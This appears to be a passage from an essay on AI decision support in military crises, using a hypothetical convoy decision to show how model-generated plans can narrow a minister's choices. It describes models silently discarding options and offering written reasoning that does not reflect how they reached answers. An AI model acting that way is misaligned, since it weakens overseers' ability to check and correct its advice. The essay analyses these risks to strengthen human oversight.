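A minister can keep her formal authority while losing most of her influence over the result. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the arrival of commercial models on Pentagon networks as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority.

Lack of time is the simplest cause. Suppose a memo offers ten options, each resting on six assumptions, and a competent official needs five minutes to check one assumption. Checking all sixty would take five hours. If the minister's office allows thirty minutes, the official can check only six. The minister can still choose any of the ten options, but nine-tenths of the assumptions behind them will be unchecked.

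Software that ranks options can narrow a commander's final decision much more than it appears to. In the US Army's planning process, staff develop courses of action, test them against the enemy's likely moves and compare them before the commander approves one. Software could do everything up to the approval. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system for generating such plans and notes that there has been little research on how AI fits into this process. If a program writes 300 plans and shows the commander three, it has rejected 297 that no person has considered. A human staff also discards options before a meeting, but the commander can ask the officer who dropped one to explain why.

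Sometimes nobody can explain why a model recommended an option, because its written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to how it reached its answer. Staff can still test a memo based on that recommendation by asking a colleague who hasn't used the model to reach the same conclusion from the memo's evidence and assumptions. If the colleague can't, the memo lacks a reason for the recommendation that the minister could examine.

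An adviser can also gain power just by giving good advice. Gans, in an economics paper also called *AI as Strategist*, uses a mathematical model to compare AI and human strategists, who can get their way by giving orders or by persuading people. He assumes that AI is strongest where data are plentiful and less credible where a decision depends on judgement. AI then needs less formal authority where its analysis is better, because people follow its advice anyway. The result depends on that assumption, but it resembles a familiar situation in government, where a private secretary has no power to decide but the minister always signs the secretary's drafts. After a year of correct fuel calculations, officials might start to give the same weight to the AI's view of Kasmar's motives, although accuracy about fuel is not evidence that it can judge motives.

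Experiments with cadets and forecasters have tested how such systems affect human thinking and decision-making, so an article in Military Strategy Magazine goes too far in calling the effect "unexplored". But those experiments didn't put a command staff through a real crisis. A ministry could test its own staff in an exercise by planting ten serious errors in the model's memos, such as a wrong harbour depth or an option that breaks a treaty. If the staff catch two, the minister's signature on their next memo gives little assurance that the memo is sound. Counting how often she rejects the model's first choice is less informative, because she might be right to accept it every time.

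### The convoy decision on the minister's desk

The minister should first work out how long she has to decide. Lorrin has fuel for 35 days, and a convoy using the nearer tankers could make its first delivery 30 days after she orders it. She can therefore wait up to five days, less whatever margin she wants for bad weather. If the memo is marked "decision required tonight", someone should explain why. She could use two of those days to call an ally and have her staff check the assumptions behind the three leading options.

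She then needs to see how far her analysts disagree about the risk of war. Half of them put the risk from a convoy at 1 per cent and the other half at 30. That split is the most important fact in the file, and an average of 15.5 per cent would hide it. The memo should also identify which claims came from a model and which of those someone has checked. She doesn't need all 300 plans, but the memo should include a page on the options the staff dropped, grouped by reason, so that she can ask for one back.

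How bad a lasting blockade would be compared with a war is a value judgement, and the memo should leave it to the leader making the final decision. If an appendix has already answered the question, an official or a software designer has made her decision for her.

She can say no only if the ministry has another plan ready. If the staff have spent four days on the convoy and an hour on sanctions, she would have to reject the convoy without a finished alternative. Moving the frigates into position is already part of the decision and needs her approval, because once they are waiting outside the zone with television crews on board, calling them home will look like a retreat. She should also approve their orders, and know whether a captain may fire when a patrol boat blocks the channel and who can recall the tankers if she is asleep.

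The minister should record, in her own words, what she chose and why she thought a lasting blockade was or wasn't worth the risk of war. The record should also include the strongest objection from her staff, the event that would make her stop the convoy, and any estimate she wrote down before reading the model's. The staff should keep the prompts, the replies and the exact version of the model. The company may have replaced that model by the time an inquiry opens, and asking the newer one what it would have advised wouldn't show what the minister read.

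The record should exist before the first tanker sails, though it can stay secret during the crisis because Kasmar would learn a great deal from it. Afterward, people will tend to remember their advice as having fit the outcome, whether the convoy got through or ended in a battle. With a record of what she knew on the day, an inquiry can judge her decision without relying on those memories or on whether she was lucky.
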